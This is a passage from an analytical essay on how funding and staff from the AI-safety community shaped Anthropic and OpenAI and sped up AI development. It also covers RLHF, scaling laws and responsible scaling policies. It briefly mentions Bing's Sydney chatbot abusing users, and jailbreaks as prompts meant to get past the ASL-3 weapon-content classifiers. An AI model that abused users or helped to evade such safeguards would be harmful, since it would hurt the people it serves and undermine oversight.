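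Ellen accepted much of this, agreeing that by 2021 venture capitalists were probably interested enough for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars anyway. Evidence published since then suggests that he conceded too much. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*, which draws on investor documents and half a dozen sources familiar with the funding rounds, reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they feared its unusual structure and emphasis on safety over commercial products. Daniela Amodei recalls that AI was not then a "supersexy, exciting thing" for investors. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, individuals dominated the early rounds, some of them angel investors associated with effective altruism, and no venture firm led a round until Spark Capital did so in 2023. Iconiq passed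 on Anthropic before later leading a $13 billion round.

Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, introduced the company to venture firms. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) advertises an interview about how 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned it down. According to the summary in Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and the founders cut their fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million.

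Midha's story makes him look far-sighted, so I would discount it a little. The summary also credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close that first round, but Bankman-Fried invested about a year later and Amazon in 2023, so it is unclear which refusals belong to which round. Still, Newcomer's sources describe the same pattern, and the absence of a venture-led round before 2023 does not depend on anyone's memory.

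Tallinn's comparison with other companies founded by people from OpenAI is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the market. Safe Superintelligence, the best known of them apart from Anthropic, was founded in 2024. Observer's *Anthropic, a ChatGPT Rival Founded by Daniela and Dario Amodei* (2023) reported that, within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic raised about $700 million in a matter of weeks, including $300 million to $400 million from Google. Investors' competition to fund AI companies in 2023 is little evidence of what the same investors would have done in May 2021.

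Tallinn could still be right that the founders would have started a company without the community's money, but wrong that it would have been the same kind of company. The venture firms were turning down a company that put safety ahead of products and limited its investors' power. The same founders might well have raised the money for an ordinary company with a chatbot to sell. Newcomer adds that Anthropic told investors it aimed to keep any venture firm from owning more than about 2 per cent, so the founders were also limiting venture capitalists' involvement. On this reading, the community's money allowed the founders to refuse the normal investment terms.

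Wealthy people outside the community also invested in Anthropic early on. Eric Schmidt joined the first round, and Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* cites reports that Hassabis, the head of a rival lab, was an early investor. Schmidt and others might have covered a good part of the first $124 million themselves. Bankman-Fried's $500 million in 2022 looks much harder to replace. He invested at a valuation of about $3 billion, up from $461 million the year before, when venture firms were still declining to invest. Without his round, Anthropic would have had to operate for nearly two years, until Google's money arrived, on $124 million and whatever else it could raise.

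Such a delay might have been fatal. In Hao's account, Anthropic's founders believed that the cost of training frontier models would keep rising, so a group that waited too long could not afford to compete. "We're on a clock," one of them recalled. The timing claim and the existence claim are hard to separate for such a lab, because a company that starts two years late may never catch up. The delay might have mattered less if Google had been willing to fund a smaller Anthropic after ChatGPT, and its eagerness to invest in early 2023 suggests that it might have been.

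#### Why the founders left

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for reasons that had little to do with donors. According to Hao, they thought Altman had let them believe they had a say over the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's release when he had already decided. Amodei asked his allies whether they needed to keep fighting for better safety practices inside OpenAI when they could break away. Musk also claims that Anthropic was founded out of distrust of Altman, but he is a poor witness because he is Altman's opponent in court. An early Anthropic employee considers Hao unreliable on the company too, but the founders' quarrel with Altman is not seriously in doubt.

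If distrust created Anthropic, the split would have happened even without Tallinn's investment. But the founders might not have been able to start a frontier lab. Without funding on terms they liked, they might have gone to Google, started a small research institute, or stayed at OpenAI and kept arguing. If they had stayed, the community's refusal to fund them would have left OpenAI with some of Altman's most senior internal critics, but also with the people who had scaled up GPT-3.

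Ellen's last argument concerns recruits and legitimacy. He thinks Anthropic could have lost a large part of its base if the broader community had discussed the danger of speeding up another company and declined to support it. Community leaders had recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic, an endorsement that venture capitalists could not have supplied.

A refusal would probably have affected who joined Anthropic more than whether it opened. The founders had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3, so they brought the most important technical knowledge. The recruits most likely to listen to the community were those who cared most about catastrophic risk. The same early employee joined in 2021 because Anthropic seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and wrote down conditions under which to quit. If people like this had stayed away, Anthropic might have been just as able to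 build powerful models, with fewer staff worried about them. Ellen accepted that refusal would have alienated the founders and lost the community influence and investment gains, but he still thought it better to coordinate against enabling another company of this kind.

### One donor or the whole community

Moskovitz and Tallinn each ask what would have happened if one donor had stepped back. That question helps a donor decide whether to give, but judging the community's support means asking what would have happened if the whole community had stepped back. Suppose a lab needs two of three friendly investors to fill its first round, and all three are willing. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have gone ahead without them, but if all three refuse, the lab has to find investors elsewhere. Their individual answers therefore don't show that the lab would have gone ahead without the group,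 though how to divide credit or blame among them is a separate problem.

Tallinn saw this difficulty and accepted that the criticism was fair "from the FDT perspective". Under functional decision theory (FDT), a person should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn used the term loosely, to mean judging policies instead of individual acts. He noted that his own policy, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, had in practice matched Moskovitz's. On this approach, he should ask what would have happened if all the like-minded investors had declined to invest.

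Tallinn cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as the contrary example, but Dai did not want this defence of his choice. He thinks people's decisions are rarely linked closely enough for FDT to give different advice from ordinary reasoning, because donors differ in risk appetite, ethics and trust in others. He declined because he did not want to signal approval and worried that a stake in the company would bias his thinking. It can still make sense to assess a group as a whole even if none of its members could have controlled it.

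The belief that AI development will accelerate regardless can help to accelerate it. In a 2026 interview with The Economist, which MyJoyOnline reported, Musk said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could be sad about it or join the club. By then he had helped to start OpenAI and founded a competitor to it. Each new lab can point to the existing ones as proof that holding back would achieve nothing, and the next lab can then point to it as well.

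The labs' histories are also connected, so testing each lab separately can understate what early support did. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was angry because Musk and Reid Hoffman had come to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans and then backed a rival. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that DeepMind would not have started without Yudkowsky's introduction, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind. Then there is a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the introduction, even though Yudkowsky gave it no money, and about the same chance for Anthropic. The 50 per cent may be too high, because Musk had quarrelled with Page, and Google might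 have alarmed him even if it had never bought DeepMind.

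## How much the support sped up AI development

Acceleration means how much sooner dangerous AI capabilities arrive because of the support. Support can cause acceleration even if the lab would have existed without it. The community could have sped up AI by making technical advances inside the labs, backing an extra competitor that made the others hurry, or drawing attention to the prospect of powerful AI.

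An advance can arrive a year early without bringing dangerous AI forward by a year. Rivals may catch up quickly, or a shortage of chips may hold everyone back until the lead no longer matters. The quantity we want is therefore

*acceleration = time by which the advance came early × share of that time that lasts until dangerous systems arrive*

If an advance came six months early and half of that speedup lasted, it brought dangerous AI forward by three months. The history of each advance provides some evidence of how early it came. Nobody has measured how much of the speedup lasted, and most of the disagreement is about that.

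### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Jared Kaplan, a close friend of Amodei who worked part-time at OpenAI, led the work on scaling laws. He, Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, all later at Anthropic, published the results in January 2020. The laws let a lab forecast a large model's performance from small ones. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training without that forecast. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

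In Karen Hao's account, Amodei pushed to train a single model on all 10,000 Nvidia V100s in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. V100s were the most powerful graphics processors (GPUs) then available for training, and people in the field considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some wanted to scale in smaller, more predictable steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and then hold it back, which would give the lab a lead it could use to work on safety.

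Amodei had powerful allies at OpenAI who also wanted to train a very large model. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet available. Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1 and led the work alongside Amodei, did not come from the safety community. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have trained a very large model, but perhaps in smaller steps and some months later.

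Google seemed the obvious rival because its researchers had invented the transformer, the design all these models use. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take his advice until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, and their leaders refused.

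The simplest way to estimate the months gained is to measure how long rivals took to match GPT-3, as Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* did in late 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta was the first to deliberately copy GPT-3 successfully, in May 2022, after 23 months. The seven months matter more, because the fastest capable rival determines when a comparable model would have appeared without GPT-3.

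But DeepMind did not match GPT-3 independently. It had begun work on Gopher's predecessors before it knew of GPT-3, which suggests it was heading the same way, but it gave the work more resources because of GPT-3. It had also hired Geoffrey Irving, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, who arrived in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models. Seeing OpenAI's results and hiring from its staff helped DeepMind catch up sooner than it would have alone.

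Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed six months to either discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. Six months looks low to me, since DeepMind took seven months to build Gopher even with OpenAI's papers. But Gopher was larger than GPT-3, and DeepMind might have matched GPT-3 a little sooner.

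Another method extends the earlier trend in computing power to estimate when it would have reached GPT-3's level. The trend across all language models before GPT-3 reaches that level in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. The trend across only the recent large language models gives a delay of nine months, and the trend across recent large models of every kind doesn't reach GPT-3's level until 2026. A combined estimate based mostly on such trends is 11 months, with a range of 5 to 17. This is not far from the timing of rivals, but the results vary widely depending on which models the analyst includes. The earlier models also include GPT-2, which many of the same people built, so the trend already contains some of the acceleration.

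Hao thinks the speedup was longer. She concluded that even in Silicon Valley, no other company put unlimited sums into scaling until ChatGPT appeared. One campaigner against the labs guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. The existence of rivals in 2021 does not refute this, because they all had GPT-3 to imitate. A former Google engineer who worked on language models thought somebody would inevitably have reached the same scale, but could not guess when. I find a speedup of six to 18 months easiest to defend for a model of GPT-3's size, though it could have been longer.

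Much of OpenAI's effect on other labs came from publishing its results. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful large language models were and how predictably they improved with size. OpenAI's GPT-3 and scaling laws papers gave them that knowledge. OpenAI seems to have delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, partly to slow the spread of that knowledge, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper by about nine months. If OpenAI had kept the scaling laws to itself, it would still have had GPT-3, but its rivals would have had less reason to build similar models. The effect of publishing should therefore be assessed separately from the effect of training.

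### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Jan Leike and others published the method in June 2017, after using it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. They developed it with safety in mind, since nobody can write down everything people want as a formula. But the same training also turns a language model that only continues a text into an assistant that answers questions, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.

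In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guesses "wildly" that his work on feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 made him one of the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten. He thinks he raised the pace of progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

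His main reason was that companies would have adopted feedback training anyway, because it was becoming more valuable. He also thought that imitation learning, in which a model trains on good answers written by people, worked nearly as well. And because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to make AI progress faster, he thought any speed-up they caused should be small.

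Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted this, was unconvinced. He argued that feedback training was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that other labs should have had it if it was so easy to replace. Yet only Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people, had built the necessary system, he said. His case is slightly stronger than he made it, because the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was two and a half years, not the year and a half he gave.

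Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot during the gap. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because its chat window was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't known how good the models had become. OpenAI trained one earlier model, text-davinci-002, on selected and written examples, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with feedback. Christiano called the improvement modest, while a commenter who had tested the older model in dialogue found ChatGPT clearly better. Comparing the two davinci models gives only a rough estimate of the effect of feedback, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between them.

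Habryka found a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, began abusing its users. He believed Microsoft had trained it with the best alternative to feedback training, and concluded that no one could sell a chatbot without feedback training. If he was right, Christiano's substitute was much worse than Christiano thought. But Habryka was an outsider guessing at how Microsoft trained Sydney. Standard tests also miss what matters most to a large company, which is how a chatbot behaves when people try to make it misbehave.

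Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and, as Kara Manke of UC Berkeley confirms, led the team that built ChatGPT. Christiano said Schulman would have done the work anyway, since he specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if somebody had persuaded him that the work removed an obstacle to selling AI. Schulman is therefore a good example of someone who would have done the work if only Christiano had held back, but it is doubtful that he would have done it if the whole community had.

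Another commenter said that the work must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that most of science consists of doing things sooner, and that doing them sooner matters. He is right, but his reply also limits his defence, because if safety researchers benefited from having feedback training early, the companies did too.

Christiano thought the strongest charge against safety-minded people was that they had helped to train language models, and that their work on feedback mattered less. But the two are hard to separate. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values, and OpenAI built bigger models partly to try feedback on harder tasks than backflips. An estimate of a few days may therefore be fair for the technique itself, but it leaves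 out much of what the research led to.

### Estimating from spending

ChatGPT's effect is harder to time than GPT-3's, because its main effect was on investors. Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate it from money, and a simplified version of their reasoning is

*time gained = extra spending ÷ total spending × how long the extra spending lasts × responsiveness*

where responsiveness is the percentage by which progress speeds up when spending rises by 1 per cent. Habryka put the extra investment at about $10 billion, out of a total in 2023 of $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT raised spending by 2 to 5 per cent. If that lasted a year and progress kept pace with spending, the gain would be 7 to 18 days. At a responsiveness of one half it would be 4 to 9 days.

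Christiano guessed that a one-year rise in AI investment would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week, and a lasting rise by one to two weeks. Including other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

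The result depends on what counts as AI investment. One commenter thought the big technology companies were spending about $50 billion in total, far less than Habryka assumed. With Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups added, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be about 7 per cent of all investment, which would raise the estimate of time gained.

Christiano at first rejected the $10 billion figure because so many other events could have had a similar effect that their total would exceed all the variation there was to explain. He later corrected himself, because the variances of independent causes add up, not their effects. A hundred independent causes that each shift investment by $10 billion produce a combined standard deviation of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. Many events could therefore each have had a large effect.

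### A rival that held back

Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep its first Claude for research rather than release it is the best-known act of restraint by a lab the community backed. In a paper she co-wrote while an OpenAI director, Helen Toner credited Anthropic with avoiding the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. The decision delayed one product by some months, but it doesn't show that the community's support slowed AI development, because without Anthropic there would have been no Claude to delay.

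Reuters reported in June 2026, in an article carried by Inside Retail, that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, its next large model. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to release a competing product as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) had already described the sudden two-week deadline and the confusion among employees who had spent the year working towards GPT-4. Reuters added that the rumours about Anthropic prompted the rush, citing four unnamed people.

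If that account is right, Anthropic's existence brought the chatbot boom forward by about 15 weeks, even though Anthropic released nothing. Holding back a product does little to slow a competitor that expects its release. The effect might have been larger, because OpenAI might otherwise have slipped past March, or smaller, because OpenAI might have given the same order out of fear of Google. Google had built chatbots called Meena and LaMDA but had used them more for playful conversation than for practical tasks, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-made summary of an interview with Schulman.

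We can also use the 15 weeks to check the two estimates of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano expected the public to discover how good the models were by the time of GPT-4 at the latest. If so, leaving out the November release would have delayed the boom by 15 weeks, and his estimate of one to four weeks implies that 7 to 27 per cent of that delay would have lasted until powerful AI. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks implies that at least half would have lasted, and perhaps all. His upper figure requires the early start to have caused further acceleration, for example by committing Google and Microsoft to a race that would have started more gently after a March launch.

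Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic continued to influence both labs after 2022. In 2023 Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. Inside Retail reports that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after OpenAI's early success with them, and that OpenAI put more into its coding product after Anthropic's Claude Code improved in late 2025. Nobody has published an estimate of by how many months this competition sped up AI development. Any estimate would also have to subtract the speedup Anthropic's founders might have produced at OpenAI if they had stayed.

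### Attention

Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models elsewhere, ahead of donated computing power and free software. That publicity came more from demonstrations of the model than from the paper, which OpenAI published without its usual blog post. For about six weeks after publication, searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. They shot up in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the model began posting examples of it writing software. ChatGPT, which anyone could try, drew attention on a far larger scale, reaching an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

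There is less evidence that warnings about powerful AI attracted the people who went on to build it. Musk has said that as a student, about twenty years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, he thought AI was one of the five things that would most affect humanity's future.

henryaj compares the community unfavourably with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and pressed the United States to build the weapon only when he thought Germany was building one. The essay argues that the AI researchers skipped the quiet stage, although it admits that nobody knows what would otherwise have happened. Secrecy could not have hidden the transformer, which Google had published. But if DeepMind and Google lacked only the knowledge that scale would pay, silence about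 the scaling laws might have bought a good part of a year.

### Whether earlier is safer

Defenders of the labs also argue that an earlier start may be safer. Weak systems in public use give warning of what stronger ones will do, and steady progress limits the "overhang" of unused chips and money. If developers hold back and the overhang grows, somebody will eventually use all of it at once, and society will meet much stronger systems with little notice. Christiano would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers who already spend heavily have less room for a sudden increase. He thinks most useful safety work will happen on systems close to the dangerous ones, and that the overhang cancels most of the benefit of avoiding feedback training to slow progress.

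Past growth rates give a rough test of "most". The computing power used to train AI models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, while under Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. If the field had waited two years, the same money would have bought twice the computing power. That equals six months of normal growth, so 18 of the 24 months of delay would have remained.

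GPT-3's own costs are less encouraging for critics. Rethink Priorities estimates that its final training run cost $12 million and that Meta's copy two years later cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much. That drop equals 2.8 doublings, or 17 months of normal growth, which would cancel all but 7 months of a two-year delay. But some of the saving came from software and methods that other labs published in the meantime, and less of that work would have existed if everyone had waited. The overhang therefore probably cancels between a quarter and 70 per cent of a two-year delay. That range doesn't count any jump in spending, which was quite possible because $12 million was a trivial sum for Google.

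The argument also assumes that the supply of chips grows independently of AI progress. After ChatGPT, Microsoft built more data centres, Nvidia increased production, and Altman sought money from the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories. Early progress therefore increased the stock of hardware it was supposed to use up. A defender can reply that even when chip supply grows quickly, less capacity sits unused if developers are buying every chip. But then powerful AI arrives more gradually and also earlier, which is worth having only if people use the warning that gradual progress gives.

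The record on warnings is mixed. ChatGPT alerted the public, and henryaj notes that by 2026 leaders of frontier labs were calling for an agreement to slow or pause development. But it also started a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka feared that two such large and careless companies would make regulation harder to pass. Another commenter thought they might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford. On safety research, Christiano admitted that he had expected the methods meant to come after training on human feedback, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on small versions of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in scale. This supports his view that safety work needs strong models, but it also means that researchers learned less from the early, weak models than he had hoped.

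Supporters who use the early-release argument have to give up some of their praise for Anthropic. If early contact with weak chatbots makes the world safer, Anthropic was wrong to hold Claude back in 2022. Anyone who defends that decision because a launch would have sped up the AI race will find it hard to count ChatGPT's early release as a benefit. The argument is also a better justification for showing the public an existing system than for building the next one as fast as possible, which was Amodei's plan for GPT-3.

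### Putting the estimates together

| What came early | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A model like GPT-3 | 6 months (range 1 to 18) | Rethink Priorities, if OpenAI had not published |
| A model like GPT-3 | 11 months (range 5 to 17) | Mostly the trend in computing power |
| A popular chatbot | About 15 weeks | OpenAI's possible launch in March 2023 |
| Powerful AI, through ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
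| Powerful AI, through ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |
| Powerful AI, through ChatGPT's feedback training | At least 4 to 8 weeks | Half of Habryka's figure, the least he attributed to feedback |
| Powerful AI, through Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |

Adding these estimates together would count the same weeks several times, because ChatGPT's effect includes that of feedback training, and ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3. The first three rows also measure how much earlier a model or product arrived, while the other four measure how much earlier powerful AI will arrive. To be comparable, the first three need to be multiplied by the share of the speedup that lasts until powerful AI arrives.

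Applying the shares implied by the ChatGPT estimates to GPT-3 gives a rough range. If GPT-3 came six months early, Christiano's 7 to 27 per cent gives two to seven weeks of acceleration, and Habryka's half or more gives 14 to 26 weeks. Neither man made this calculation. The share for GPT-3 could be lower, since rivals had longer to catch up, or higher, since GPT-3 convinced them to start. If GPT-3 came 18 months early, the figures triple, reaching the full 18 months at Habryka's upper end.

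The community is responsible for only part of any such total, because Radford, Sutskever and Altman also wanted bigger models. Yet, as with the donors, considering who could have replaced one person at a time makes the total too small. For example, Anthropic was the most obvious alternative to OpenAI for building ChatGPT in 2022, since it had a working chatbot months earlier. But if the whole community had held back, Anthropic would probably not have been an alternative either, leaving Google, which had the technology but had not turned it into a product.

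## What safety-minded staff changed inside the labs

Supporters count the safer practices at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a benefit of sending people worried about AI risk to work there, though some of those people also did research that sped AI up. A practice counts as a benefit only if the lab would not have adopted it without them. A law, a nervous customer or a scandal would have forced some of the labs' precautions within a year or two, but people often wrongly credit the safety staff with all of them.

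### Hires and runners-up

Hiring one person changes what at least two people do. The person who takes the job gives up other work, and the runner-up does something else instead. The effect of the hire is therefore

*effect = (hire at the lab + runner-up elsewhere) − (runner-up at the lab + hire elsewhere)*

Suppose, on an invented scale of useful safety work, the hire would contribute 10 points at the lab or 7 at a non-profit, and the runner-up would contribute 6 at the lab or 4 elsewhere. Choosing the hire over the runner-up then adds (10 + 4) − (6 + 7) = 1 point, a tenth of the hire's contribution at the lab. If the lab would otherwise have left the job empty, the hire adds 3 points. The effect can be much larger for a senior post. If the runner-up would have made the lab less safe by 5 points and done nothing useful elsewhere, the effect is (10 + 0) − (−5 + 7) = 8 points.

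In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) works through much of this reasoning for his own case. A philosopher, he had led the foundation's team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left in autumn 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world because it was unusually likely to do things that a frontier lab can do better than outsiders, such as studying the strongest models, showing the public their alarming behaviour, setting an example for the industry and arguing for regulation. He expected this to outweigh Anthropic's part in worsening the race, but he was "less sure than I'd like to be". He distrusted any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its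 business. He also thought that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, although a particular person's work can push the other way.

Carlsmith felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he warned in a footnote that anyone making this comparison must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be arguing for caution at OpenAI or DeepMind, and others might be working in universities or government, or building models for another company. He did not estimate how much that would matter. He also thought this technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan. One reader called the post a full justification for not taking the job. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently.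 Carlsmith wrote the post before he started the job, so it is only evidence of what a careful person expected to achieve.

What staff would otherwise do has become a more important question as Anthropic has grown. A researcher who had worked on the first proposal for responsible scaling policies estimated in April 2026 that Anthropic employed most of the safety community's talent, weighted by skill. Two years earlier he had thought it was the largest employer but had less than half. His estimate is a personal judgement, not a head count, and others objected that much of the work on policy, forecasting and public opinion happens elsewhere. Technical researchers do have a reason to cluster at Anthropic, because they want access to the strongest models.

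If the estimate is roughly right, the runner-up for a safety job at Anthropic is usually also capable and worried about catastrophic risk, so the next hire makes little difference. The same person might change more at a lab with few such staff, or in a government. As with the donors, the whole group's effect on Anthropic is larger than the sum of its members' individual effects, but the loss elsewhere is also larger than any one person's choice suggests.

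### Research

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in December 2022, is the best-known safety method from Anthropic. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. Those choices replace the human judgements used in ordinary feedback training, so fewer people have to read disturbing material. Anyone can also read the principles.

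Anyone selling a chatbot needs some method of this kind, as Microsoft learned from Sydney, so customers would probably have forced the labs to find an inexpensive way of making models behave. The staff deserve more credit for the openness, which few customers would insist on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, praises Anthropic for publishing both the specifications for its models' behaviour and its system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. It is less clear how much this openness reduces catastrophic risk. Carlsmith himself has some sympathy for the argument that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their specifications. If that is right, better specifications help only a little.

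Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had much less commercial appeal in its early years, so safety-minded staff have a stronger claim to credit for it. Chris Olah led such work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In October 2023 Anthropic published results from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many pieces that people can often interpret, with only a few active at once. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, a small group outside the big labs, had published the same idea for small language models a few weeks earlier, so it would have appeared without Anthropic. But in May 2024 Anthropic applied it to one of its own commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, which no outsider could have done.

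The benefit of interpretability research so far looks modest. Some reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned the industry's reliance on it because "detection is not prevention". The researcher who made the talent estimate listed ambitious interpretability among several programmes that had not produced major results. It could still do so later, and that success would depend partly on years of work that few companies would have funded for profit.

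### The responsible scaling policy

Karnofsky helped to devise responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. An RSP is a lab's published rules tying further development or release to safety measures. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. If a model crossed a set level of capability, for example by giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon, the policy required the company to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company could not put them in place in time, it would pause.

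The clearest change came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Separate models called classifiers now screen users' messages and Claude's replies for material on chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers have to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant without something very like the RSP. Researchers gave the classifiers priority because the policy required them. Many departments then had to cooperate to keep the filters cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners who host Claude to run the filters too. When people later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

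Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since the RSP was his main job at Anthropic and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he says he is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, and he does not think weapons made by novices are among the gravest dangers. He thinks the policy also increased effort on security, but may have drawn attention to preventing theft of model weights (the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) at the expense of duller, more general protection.

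The ASL-3 filters still pass the test better than anything else the staff did, because they annoyed paying customers and no American or European law yet required them. OpenAI introduced comparable protections for its ChatGPT agent two months later, so Anthropic may have brought such protections forward by only two months. But OpenAI was following its own framework, published after Anthropic's, which may have influenced it.

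The spread of such frameworks is the second achievement supporters claim. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish something of the kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 other companies with such frameworks. Governments were also pressing for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, so some version would probably have spread without Anthropic. The staff can claim credit for the form the frameworks took and for getting them into use before the laws existed, which gave the laws' drafters policies to copy.

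The frameworks that copied the original were weaker, however. The Future of Life Institute found that these newer frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. Many contain nothing about stopping a model's release.

#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened its rules as the more demanding ones came closer to applying. The first version let the company relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second, in October 2024, let it do so if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. Critics complained that Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision on 14 May 2025, the month the company first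 applied ASL-3. Karnofsky thinks protection against sophisticated insiders was never realistic in the time available.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now presents the hardest safeguards, such as protecting weights from hostile states, as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also has to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that covers some models it uses only internally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

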